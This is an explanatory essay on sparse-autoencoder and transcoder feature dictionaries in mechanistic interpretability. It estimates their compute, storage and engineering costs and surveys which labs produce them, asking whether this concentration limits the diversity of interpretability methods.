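# Concentration of feature-dictionary production in a few AI labs, and its effect on the diversity of interpretability methods

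## Feature dictionaries and the claim about concentration

A feature dictionary is a trained list of directions that researchers use to describe what happens inside a neural network. Dictionaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs by splitting it into parts and studying them separately. There are many possible ways to split a network, called decompositions. By January 2025, methods that learn dictionaries had become the most popular decomposition methods that need no human labels, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than fifteen organisations. A handful of organisations produce the large public suites of dictionaries and all dictionaries for closed frontier models (the most capable models, whose weights outsiders cannot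 obtain). This raises the question of whether a few laboratories have narrowed the field to their own method by making the tools that everyone else uses.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers can talk about directions in that space. In layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. This gives the individual numbers special significance, and researchers call them neurons. Elsewhere, individual numbers mean little. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), one could scramble the coordinates of the word vectors,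 unscramble them in the next set of weights, and have an identical model.

The obvious way to interpret a neural network is to record what each neuron responds to. This works for some neurons in vision models, such as those that detect curves, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

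The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, in directions that were no longer at right angles. Because the directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal for the features near it. But rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step at the output can set the weak signals to zero.

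Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still left open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful in practice.

If superposition does occur, researchers can try to train networks that have none, or they can try to disentangle it afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried the first approach and gave it up because training can give a neuron several meanings even without superposition. For example, suppose a network has one on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits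 its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. The remaining option was to learn the directions from the activations of a trained network.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. In the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, with the letters simplified, it takes an activation x of n numbers and computes

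f = σ(Wx + b)  (the encoder)

x̂ = Df + c  (the decoder)

Here f has M numbers, where M is much larger than n, and almost all of them are zero. The function σ produces these zeros. The "JumpReLU" version sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the columns together are the dictionary. A single entry is called a latent. McDougall and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because a learned direction may or may not match a concept in the model. Ideally it does, as in the example on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page of a feature for words related to cats, which the input "I like cats" activates.

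Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and λ is the penalty for each one. Bricken and colleagues used a slightly different penalty, the sum of the latents' values (known as L1). In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents.

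A tiny case shows the mechanics. Let n = 3 and M = 6, and let the six latents point both ways along each axis:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (−1, 0, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 1, 0) and d₄ = (0, −1, 0)
- d₅ = (0, 0, 1) and d₆ = (0, 0, −1)

Suppose the encoder measures how far x points along each direction dᵢ and zeroes any score below 0.5, with b and c both zero. For x = (2, 0.1, −1), the raw scores are 2, −2, 0.1, −0.1, −1 and 1. The encoder keeps only the first and last, so f = (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and x̂ = 2d₁ + d₆ = (2, 0, −1). The reconstruction error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total loss is 0.01 + 2λ. Keeping d₃ as well would remove the error and make the total loss 3λ, so the sparser answer has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.01.

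The same example shows a weakness. If a latent that points along (2, 0, −1) replaces one of the idle latents, and the encoder is adjusted to match, the SAE reconstructs x equally well from that latent alone, at a loss of 0.01 + λ. The new dictionary scores better on this activation, whether or not the network treats that combination as a single feature. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether SAEs learn such false compounds, which other researchers had already found in toy models. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, larger and sparser dictionaries have one latent per data point and explain nothing.

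Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents from 8 billion recorded activations of a 512-neuron layer. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Both teams got their training data by running the model over text and recording its internal values. This step, called harvesting activations, requires the model's weights.

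A transcoder is closely related to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input rather than reconstructing its own input, so it stands in for the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder, like the one built at Anthropic for *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), predicts the outputs of all the MLP layers together. Each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and every later one.

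### How a dictionary becomes a reference

A finished dictionary is a few matrices of numbers. For other people to reuse it, somebody has to publish it, label its features, and make it easy to load and browse.

Google DeepMind published the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover its open-weight Gemma 3 models, under a licence that permits reuse with credit. Labelling latents is harder than publishing them, because no team can go through millions by hand, so language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline in which a program runs the SAE over ten million tokens, collects forty short passages that activate a given latent, and asks a language model what they have in common. A language model then receives that description with other passages and tries to pick out the ones that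 activate the latent. The label's score is the model's accuracy on this task. The pipeline costs roughly $200 per million latents, which is cheap enough to run on every latent.

The labels are uneven, though, and anyone who reuses a dictionary with its labels also takes on the bad ones. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% never fired on their sample, so there was nothing to describe. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, argue that plain-language labels can be vague and inconsistent, and may need to be redone by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, got better labels from an AI agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them.

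SAELens is an open-source library that loads a published dictionary with one command. The example on its front page loads a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The release's name ends in "canonical", which marks it as a starting point for newcomers but isn't evidence that its latents are right. Google's download page for *Gemma Scope 2* also includes SAELens code. However, according to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the library will load any dictionary that anyone has uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the right tag.

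People browse feature dictionaries mostly on Neuronpedia, a website where they can look up a latent, see the text that activates it, and turn it up or down to see how the model's behaviour changes. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site opened in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations. In early 2024 Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site around what researchers wanted, which at the time was largely SAEs. Its search now covers 50 million latents and other vectors.

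*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that the loader and the browser come from the same organisation, Decode Research. Anthropic is one of Neuronpedia's funders. Even laboratories that can afford their own dictionaries use the shared ones. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools, the graphs for Gemma models used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

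### The claim in five links

The worry about concentration is a chain of five claims, and each of them can fail separately:

1. Dictionaries for large models cost too much for most research groups.
2. So only a few groups make them.
3. So the field studies networks through those groups' method.
4. So rival decompositions get too little money, compute and attention to develop.
5. This matters because the dominant method may be wrong, or may capture only part of what networks do.

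The cost of feature dictionaries depends heavily on how much of a model they cover. McDougall and colleagues describe full suites as expensive compared with simpler techniques such as probing, which trains a small classifier to detect one chosen concept. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, but that the cost relative to the model itself was unclear because nobody had publicly applied the method to every part of a model. A dictionary for a single layer takes much less work to produce. Neuronpedia lists several by individual researchers, including one for a model with 32 billion parameters.

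Producers might be few because of restricted access as well as cost. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two barriers: the owners of closed models withhold the weights and activations, and even open models are so large that most academic labs cannot pay for the experiments. A grant helps only with the second barrier, so the second link could hold for closed models even if dictionaries were free to train.

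"Concentration" can also refer to production, access or method. Production is concentrated when few groups train dictionaries. Access is concentrated when few people can use or check the results. Method is concentrated when most of the field's work relies on one kind of decomposition. If that reliance is heavy enough, it creates a methodological monoculture, in which a single flaw would affect most findings. Gemma Scope 2 has a single producer but open access. For GPT-4, production and access were both closed. Gao and colleagues released their dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, but only a viewer for the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary.

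The diversity of methods can vary independently of who produces feature dictionaries and who has access to them. If a hundred universities each trained their own SAEs, no producer would dominate, but they would all be using the same method. A single lab can also produce several kinds of tools. The releases that Neuronpedia currently features include two from Anthropic that are not feature dictionaries, an attention-head browser and a tool that translates internal states into text. Open release widens access to dictionaries but may reduce the diversity of methods, because free dictionaries make every other method seem like more work by comparison.

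The causal claim becomes hard to establish at the third link, which requires some evidence that researchers would have chosen differently without ready-made dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write that the field replaced neurons with dictionaries as its basic units, largely because latents scored as more interpretable than neurons on automated tests. That is an ordinary scientific reason to change tools. Bricken and colleagues also credit other researchers with investigating SAEs independently, before any large public suite existed.

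The fourth link needs a similar comparison, and the answer may differ between rival methods. Neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training, so a shortage of compute cannot be what holds back research on them, though a shortage of people or interest could. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights rather than its activations into simple components, needs its own training runs, so tight budgets are more likely to limit it.

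There are reasons to doubt that dictionaries are the right decomposition. If they were, having a few rich laboratories make them for everybody would be a sensible way to save money, and the fifth link would fail. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the active late-layer latents in 13 open transcoders closely match single neurons, while the others vary more from one training run to the next. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes toy networks whose behaviour the transcoder reproduced through steps the networks did not use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons could replace cross-layer transcoders in their own procedure, and that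 better methods would probably emerge.

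## What dictionaries cost: the producers' accounts

The first step in the argument is the claim that dictionaries for large models cost too much for most research groups. The producers' figures give this claim mixed support. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope suite took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, while practitioners put the cost of six small SAEs at about $1. Both figures are plausible, because the first covers more than 2,000 dictionaries across whole models and the second covers a quick experiment on one layer.

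### Counting the operations

An SAE with M latents, for a layer of width n, has nM weights in its encoder and nM in its decoder, or about 2nM parameters in all. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so running the SAE on one token's activations takes about 4nM operations. Training also requires gradients, which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight. Computing them takes about twice as many operations as running the SAE, or 8nM, for a total of about 12nM per token.

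Somebody also has to harvest the activations. Running a language model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token. If S dictionaries of the same size share one harvest of D tokens, the whole job takes

C = D(2P + 12nMS)

The formula leaves out failed runs, data movement and the extra computation attention needs on long texts, but it fits the one detailed timing Google DeepMind gives. Eight TPUv3 chips (an older Google AI processor) took 45 milliseconds to train an SAE with 131,072 latents on a batch of 4,096 activations, at about 51% of the chips' theoretical speed. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 52%. At that pace, training on the 8 billion tokens Google DeepMind used for a dictionary of this size takes about a day.

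We convert operations into hours and dollars by assuming an Nvidia H100 GPU with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, running at 40% of that peak and renting for $3 an hour. At that rate, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour.

### One dictionary

The $1 experiment trains six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents and a different sparsity, on 200 million tokens. The formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about an hour on one H100, so the quoted price is about right. Two-thirds of the computation goes to harvesting activations. This is enough to test a new training idea, but it uses a twentieth of the tokens that Google DeepMind used to train its smallest published dictionaries.

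A larger model raises the cost less than one might expect. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of width 5,376, according to the model printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). An SAE with 262,144 latents for one of those layers has 2.8 billion parameters. Training it on 4 billion tokens takes 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 48 H100-hours. Harvesting takes up to 150 more H100-hours, because the whole 27-billion-parameter model must process the same text. The total is about $600.

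For a single dictionary, harvesting activations costs more than training when the number of latents, M, is below P/(6n), which is about 840,000 for Gemma 3 27B. A group that wants one modest dictionary for a large model therefore spends most of its money on running the model.

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so the P in the formula is far smaller than a trillion. Goodfire recorded activations at a single layer for 3 billion tokens. Ten machines, each with eight GPUs, processed 14,000 tokens per second apiece and finished in six hours. This took 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,400 at the assumed price.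 The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

The low price depended on skilled engineering. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken close to a week on the same machines. Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models quickly by joining unrelated documents into one batch and cutting long documents into pieces. They therefore had to trace every activation back to its original token, and they also had to copy the activations off the GPUs without stalling the model. Goodfire then trained an SAE and used it to steer the model, but published neither the dictionary's size nor a measure of its quality. The post therefore shows that harvesting activations from a model this large is cheap, but gives much less evidence about what a good dictionary for it would cost.

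Memory is another obstacle for small groups, because the SAE has to fit on their GPUs. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire researcher posting as chanind-goodfire compared 72 SAEs that differed in numerical precision, using one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The main saving came from the optimiser, which keeps running averages for every parameter. Storing those averages in 8 bits and the weights in 16, instead of everything in 32, cut memory to 45% and made training 1.41 times as fast at 262,144 latents. Recomputing large intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halved memory again but slowed each step. With both changes, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents fitted on one H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B. At the speed of that test, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost $80.

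The 8-bit averages that make this saving possible also cause errors that standard tests miss. On 113 classification tasks, chanind-goodfire found no detectable loss from them. But on the unusually large activations at the start of a text, which the SAEs had not been trained on, the reconstruction error in Gemma was 23 times that of full precision. Rounding each number up or down at random, with the closer value proportionally more likely, reduced the error to about twice that of full precision. In a design that learns a threshold for each latent, like Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries, the 8-bit averages also raised the number of active latents per token from 17 to 70. Keeping the threshold's averages in full precision largely fixed this in a shorter test. The million-latent run lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that an SAE of that size fits on one GPU but not that it would work well.

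Training a single dictionary can also take a great deal of compute. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, but if it were 12,288, the width of GPT-3, the formula would give 10²³ operations for this one dictionary at one layer, about a third of GPT-3's training compute.

Gao and colleagues avoided much of that arithmetic with sparse kernels, GPU routines that skip the zeros. The 12nM operations consist of six matrix multiplications of 2nM each. The encoder's forward pass has to score every latent to find the active ones. The other five multiplications involve only the few active latents, so skipping the rest can cut the total by up to a factor of six. Even then, the largest SAE had to be split into 512 parts across many GPUs, and a naive implementation could be ten times slower.

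OpenAI's dictionary also wasted fewer latents than Anthropic's. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that 65% of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues started each latent's encoder and decoder pointing the same way and added a training term that revives dead latents, which increased computation by about 10%. Only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead at the end of training. By that count, OpenAI got more working latents from a dictionary about half the size.

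### One dictionary for every layer

Circuit analysis, which follows a computation through the network, needs dictionaries at many layers. The table gives the cost of training these dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B, with 262,144 latents each and no sparse kernels. "Three per layer" means separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total that layers read from and add to).

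| SAEs for Gemma 3 27B | Tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 billion | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 48 | 0.003% |
| One per layer (62) | 4 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2,900 | 0.2% |
| Three per layer (186) | 4 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,100 | 0.5% |
| Three per layer, two sparsities (372) | 8 billion | 4.6 × 10²² | 33,000 | 2% |

Harvesting 4 billion tokens adds 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations if all the dictionaries share it, only 5% of the compute for one SAE per layer. The last column assumes that Google trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens at 6P operations per token, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in all. The true shares are somewhat lower because, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another model, and running that other model also takes compute.

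The assumed 40% of peak speed may be too high for a small group. The fastest timing that chanind-goodfire reports for ordinary training steps with 262,144 latents is equivalent to about 24% of peak. At that speed, training would need nearly 5,000 hours instead of 2,900. One SAE per layer for a 27-billion-parameter model would still cost only about $15,000, which a university group with a grant could pay.

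The published suites cost more mainly because their makers trained each dictionary several times. Google DeepMind's main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs, each for a particular model, location and size. But the best number of active latents depends on the use, so the team trained most of them at several sparsities and released over 2,000. By the formula, training one SAE for every entry in the published list would take 1.2 × 10²² operations. Training each at five sparsities would take about 6 × 10²², or 19% of GPT-3's training compute on the usual figures of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. That is almost exactly the reported total, so repeated runs account for about four-fifths of the operations. At the assumed price, the GPU time for all of Gemma Scope would cost about $130,000.

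No comparable figure exists for Gemma Scope 2, but one can be estimated from McDougall and colleagues' list of dictionaries. For the 27B model alone, the part that covers every layer has 744 SAEs and 496 transcoders, with two sizes and two sparsities at each location, and each transcoder both with and without an added linear shortcut. The larger half of those SAEs, shown in the last row of the table, have 965 billion parameters in total. The figure of "over 1 trillion" for the whole suite in the team's release announcement must therefore be a cautious minimum. The team then fine-tuned a second version of every dictionary for the chat models, which was quicker than training from scratch.

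Central production makes sense for a suite of this kind because the cost per use falls as more people use it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary is a one-time cost that yields millions of latents, whereas probing may require a separate dataset for each concept.

### Storage and engineering

A team that wants to train many dictionaries on the same activations has to store those activations. For Gemma 3 27B, storing activations from three locations in each of 62 layers, for 4 billion tokens at 2 bytes per number, would take 8 petabytes if every location had width 5,376. The printout in Ji shows that the attention output is only 4,096 wide, which lowers the total to 7.4 petabytes.

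For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind stored activations at 4 bytes per number, which took up about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes). McDougall and colleagues report about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2. If they again used 4 bytes per number and 8 billion tokens, the SAEs for the 27B model account for nearly 30 petabytes of that total.

Whether storing activations is cheaper than regenerating them depends on who owns the disks. Google DeepMind calculates that storing them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. A group that rents storage could easily find regeneration cheaper. Activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. At an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them for a month costs $2,200, while regenerating them takes about 100 H100-hours, or $300. At the same storage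 price, the 7.4 petabytes for Gemma 3 27B would cost nearly $150,000 a month, far more than training the dictionaries.

A smaller group can avoid storing activations by training the SAE while the model runs and discarding them as it goes. Google DeepMind notes that this works better when disk space is short or when the team already knows exactly which settings it wants. But each change of settings requires running the model again to harvest new activations. Harvesting separately for each layer of Gemma 3 27B, stopping the model at that layer each time, would take about 6.7 × 10²¹ operations, more than training one SAE per layer. Large stores of activations let a laboratory try many settings without rerunning the model. A group without them can still make dictionaries, but it has to get more of its choices right the first time.

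Disks also have to be fast. An SAE is so shallow that a GPU finishes each batch almost at once and sits idle until the next one arrives. Google DeepMind needed more than a gibibyte per second to supply one training run on Gemma 2 9B, and it had many runs going. It built servers that read each batch once and passed it to all the runs that used the same location in the model.

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* identifies engineering as one of the major bottlenecks in the field and gives two examples. The first is shuffling. Activations from the same document resemble each other, so an SAE trained on them in order can learn false patterns. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had 100 terabytes of activations to shuffle. Under its original method, every job read the whole dataset to produce a small share of the output, which eventually took days.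 The engineers switched to a method in which each job reads only its own share of the data and scatters it among many files, which other jobs then shuffle separately. The second example is finding the text that activates each of several million latents, which also needed a system spread over many machines.

The interpretability team had 18 people at the time and was looking for at least five more senior engineers. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, six months of one engineer's time costs more than the GPU time for all of Gemma Scope. The post is a recruitment advertisement, so the team had a reason to stress how much engineering matters, but this estimate supports the claim. For a suite, skilled labour probably costs more than computation, and repeated runs make up most of the computation. Some of the labour needs doing only once for the whole field, if whoever does it publishes the code.

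### Dictionaries that span several layers

Cross-layer transcoders are much harder to pay for. Each latent needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one, whereas a latent in an ordinary transcoder needs only one. With M latents at each of L layers, the number of decoder vectors is

M(L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = ML(L + 1)/2

A cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder from each layer to that layer and every later one, so a 4-layer model needs 10 decoders, compared with 4 for single-layer transcoders. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and would need 1,953 decoders instead of 62. With 262,144 latents per layer, its cross-layer transcoder would have 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 175 billion for a full set of single-layer transcoders.

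Sparse kernels remove most of the extra arithmetic, because each token needs only the decoder vectors of its active latents. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of operations then grows roughly linearly with the number of layers, rather than quadratically. The parameters still take up memory even when a token doesn't use them, so the team also had to split the decoders across many devices.

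They saved further time by starting from the single-layer dictionaries they already had. Joining these together produced many copies of the same concept, because neighbouring layers often represent the same things. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. Training began with many active latents per token, and they gradually lowered the number over 50,000 steps. In the example they plot, a multi-layer dictionary for the 1B model, the latents stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in the single-layer dictionaries.

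Anyone who has a single-layer suite can therefore build a multi-layer one with less compute. That favours the existing producers, although Google's open release lets outsiders start from the same dictionaries. Even with these savings, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained a related design called a crosscoder, which covered just four layers at a time.

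### Finding every rare concept

All these dictionaries are incomplete, and completing one could cost far more than producing these did. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found dedicated latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

They then took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared how often each word occurred in text with whether the dictionary had a latent for it. Common concepts nearly always had one and rare concepts usually did not. A concept had an even chance of inclusion when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A dictionary with a million live latents would tend to include concepts that occur about once in a million tokens. By extrapolation, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs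 once in a billion tokens.

It also needs more data. If the SAE has to meet a concept c times to learn it, and the concept has frequency p, then training needs c/p tokens as well as 1/p latents. The cost for one layer is

12n × (1/p) × (c/p) = 12nc/p²

A concept ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much compute to find. To find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the dictionary for one layer of Gemma 3 27B would need 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the compute that trained the model. This assumes c = 100, since nobody has measured c. Repeating this at all 62 layers would take about 175 times the model's training compute. When Anthropic announced the results for its own model, it likewise said that finding a full set of features with the methods it had in 2024 would take vastly more compute than training the model did.

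Even concepts this rare appear often enough for the model to learn, since a one-in-a-billion concept turns up 14,000 times in 14 trillion training tokens. But the argument depends on several premises that may not hold.

The most important assumption is that every concept needs its own latent. Templeton and colleagues themselves give a counterexample in which a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state together pick out New York City. A thousand latents can form almost half a million pairs, so a dictionary may represent far more concepts than it has entries. These combinations are less useful for searching, because an auditor can watch a single latent for a dangerous concept but has no obvious way to guess which combination of ordinary latents would represent it.

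The extrapolation is also long, since a billion latents is some eighty times the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary. The test concepts were all single, unambiguous words. The assumption that data must grow in proportion to latents may also be too pessimistic. In their GPT-4 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the number of latents. On that trend, ten times as many latents would need 45 times as much compute instead of 100. They add that the trend must break down eventually, because each latent would get less and less data. They lacked the compute to check the trend at 16 million latents by training that SAE until it levelled off.

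Treating the 62 layers as separate jobs probably overstates the cost too, because McDougall and colleagues found so many duplicate latents across layers. Sparse kernels would reduce it by up to a factor of six. Together, these corrections might lower the estimate a lot, but it would have to fall by a factor of 175 just to match the cost of training the model. The argument looks sound for a complete list in which every rare concept has its own entry, but it is less clear whether anyone needs such a list. chanind-goodfire tested dictionaries of 32,768 to 524,288 latents on the same 113 classification tasks and found no measurable benefit from the larger ones, though these tasks cover fairly ordinary concepts and so are a poor test of rare ones.

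There may also be a much cheaper way to find particular rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to Claude's own training data, so when a concept's latent was missing, they could not tell whether the cause was the concept's rarity in Claude's data or in the SAE's. If the cause is rarity in the SAE's data, a group could choose text in which the concept is a thousand times more common. By the formula, that would cut the compute needed to find it by a factor of a million. A university could then afford a good dictionary of, say, virology. But the group would have to choose the subject beforehand, and one of the main attractions of dictionaries is that they can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for.

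## Who has built dictionaries, and for which models

Many groups have made a dictionary for one layer of a small model, since doing so can cost a few dollars. Far fewer have made dictionaries for closed models or very large open-weight models, or suites that cover every layer of a model at several sizes.

The table lists the largest releases and a sample of smaller ones. It cannot be complete, because anyone can upload a dictionary to Hugging Face. Latent counts are per dictionary, except for the cross-layer transcoder, whose count is the total across all layers.

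| Producer | Model | Date | Kind | Latents | Layers | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | SAE | 34 million | One | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | June 2024 | SAE | 16 million | One | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 Small | June 2024 | SAE | 33,000 and 131,000 | All | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | July 2024 | SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | All | Yes |
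| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 27B | July 2024 | SAE | 131,000 | Three of 46 | Yes |
| Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | October 2024 | SAE, transcoder | 33,000 and 131,000 | All | Yes |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | January 2025 | SAE | 65,000 | One | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025 | Cross-layer transcoder | 30 million | All | No |
| Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | September 2025 | SAE | 131,000 | Several | Yes |
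| Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | December 2025 | SAE, transcoder, crosscoder | 16,000 to 1 million | All | Yes |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | Undated | SAE | Not published | One | Not announced |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | May 2026 | SAE | 33,000 to 131,000 | All | Yes |
| Alibaba (AI Data) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat versions | June 2026 | SAE | 16,000 and 65,000 for the 1.7B | All; nine of 36 for the 8B | Promised |
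| A volunteer | Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | SAE | 41,000 | All | Yes |

### Closed frontier models

Building a feature dictionary for a closed model requires the model's weights. Only the developer and any partners it chooses have these, so the developer controls who can build one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have described dictionaries for their own closed models without releasing the weights. Google DeepMind said it made Gemma Scope partly because the wider community finds it harder to build on work with proprietary models. Google's public suites cover only Gemma, not its closed Gemini models.

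The closed dictionaries are much larger than the public ones. Google's largest public dictionaries have about a million latents each, while Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million, excluding dead latents. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 30 million latents across all its SAEs, about as many as Anthropic trained for a single layer.

But the models they describe are old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newest of the three, in 2024. The developers may well have unpublished dictionaries for newer models, so the public record shows only the minimum they have built.

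### Large open-weight models

Very few dictionaries exist for the largest open-weight models, although nobody needs permission to build one. Every dictionary in the table for a model above 35 billion parameters comes from Goodfire. The company has also released SAEs for R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Neuronpedia lists an SAE by Bartosz Cywinski for a smaller model, Olmo 3 32B from the Allen Institute for AI.

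These dictionaries also cover few layers. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers only one of the model's 80 layers (layer 50), which is too few for circuit analysis.

Skill and demand probably matter more than compute in explaining the shortage, since harvesting activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi cost roughly $1,400 on the previous section's assumptions. The work on Kimi required skilled engineering. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, while a model of Kimi's size needs billions, so a researcher with a new idea about dictionaries has little reason to test it on Kimi first. A second producer could enter this market without anyone's permission, so Goodfire's position is much weaker than that of a closed model's developer.

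### Models under about 30 billion parameters

Most producers work on smaller models. Google DeepMind has the most extensive suites, and it called one of them, Gemma Scope 2, the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that it knew of (Google DeepMind, 2025). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built Llama Scope, which has 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes at each of four places in the model's 32 layers.

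The Chinese technology company Alibaba has two separate suites. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven of the team's own models with a total of 544 SAEs. Five models have two SAEs per layer that differ in sparsity. The other two, mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion parameters, have a narrow and a wide SAE per layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published a month later by another Alibaba team with the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes dictionaries for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The team reports using 14 GPUs and promises to release the weights.

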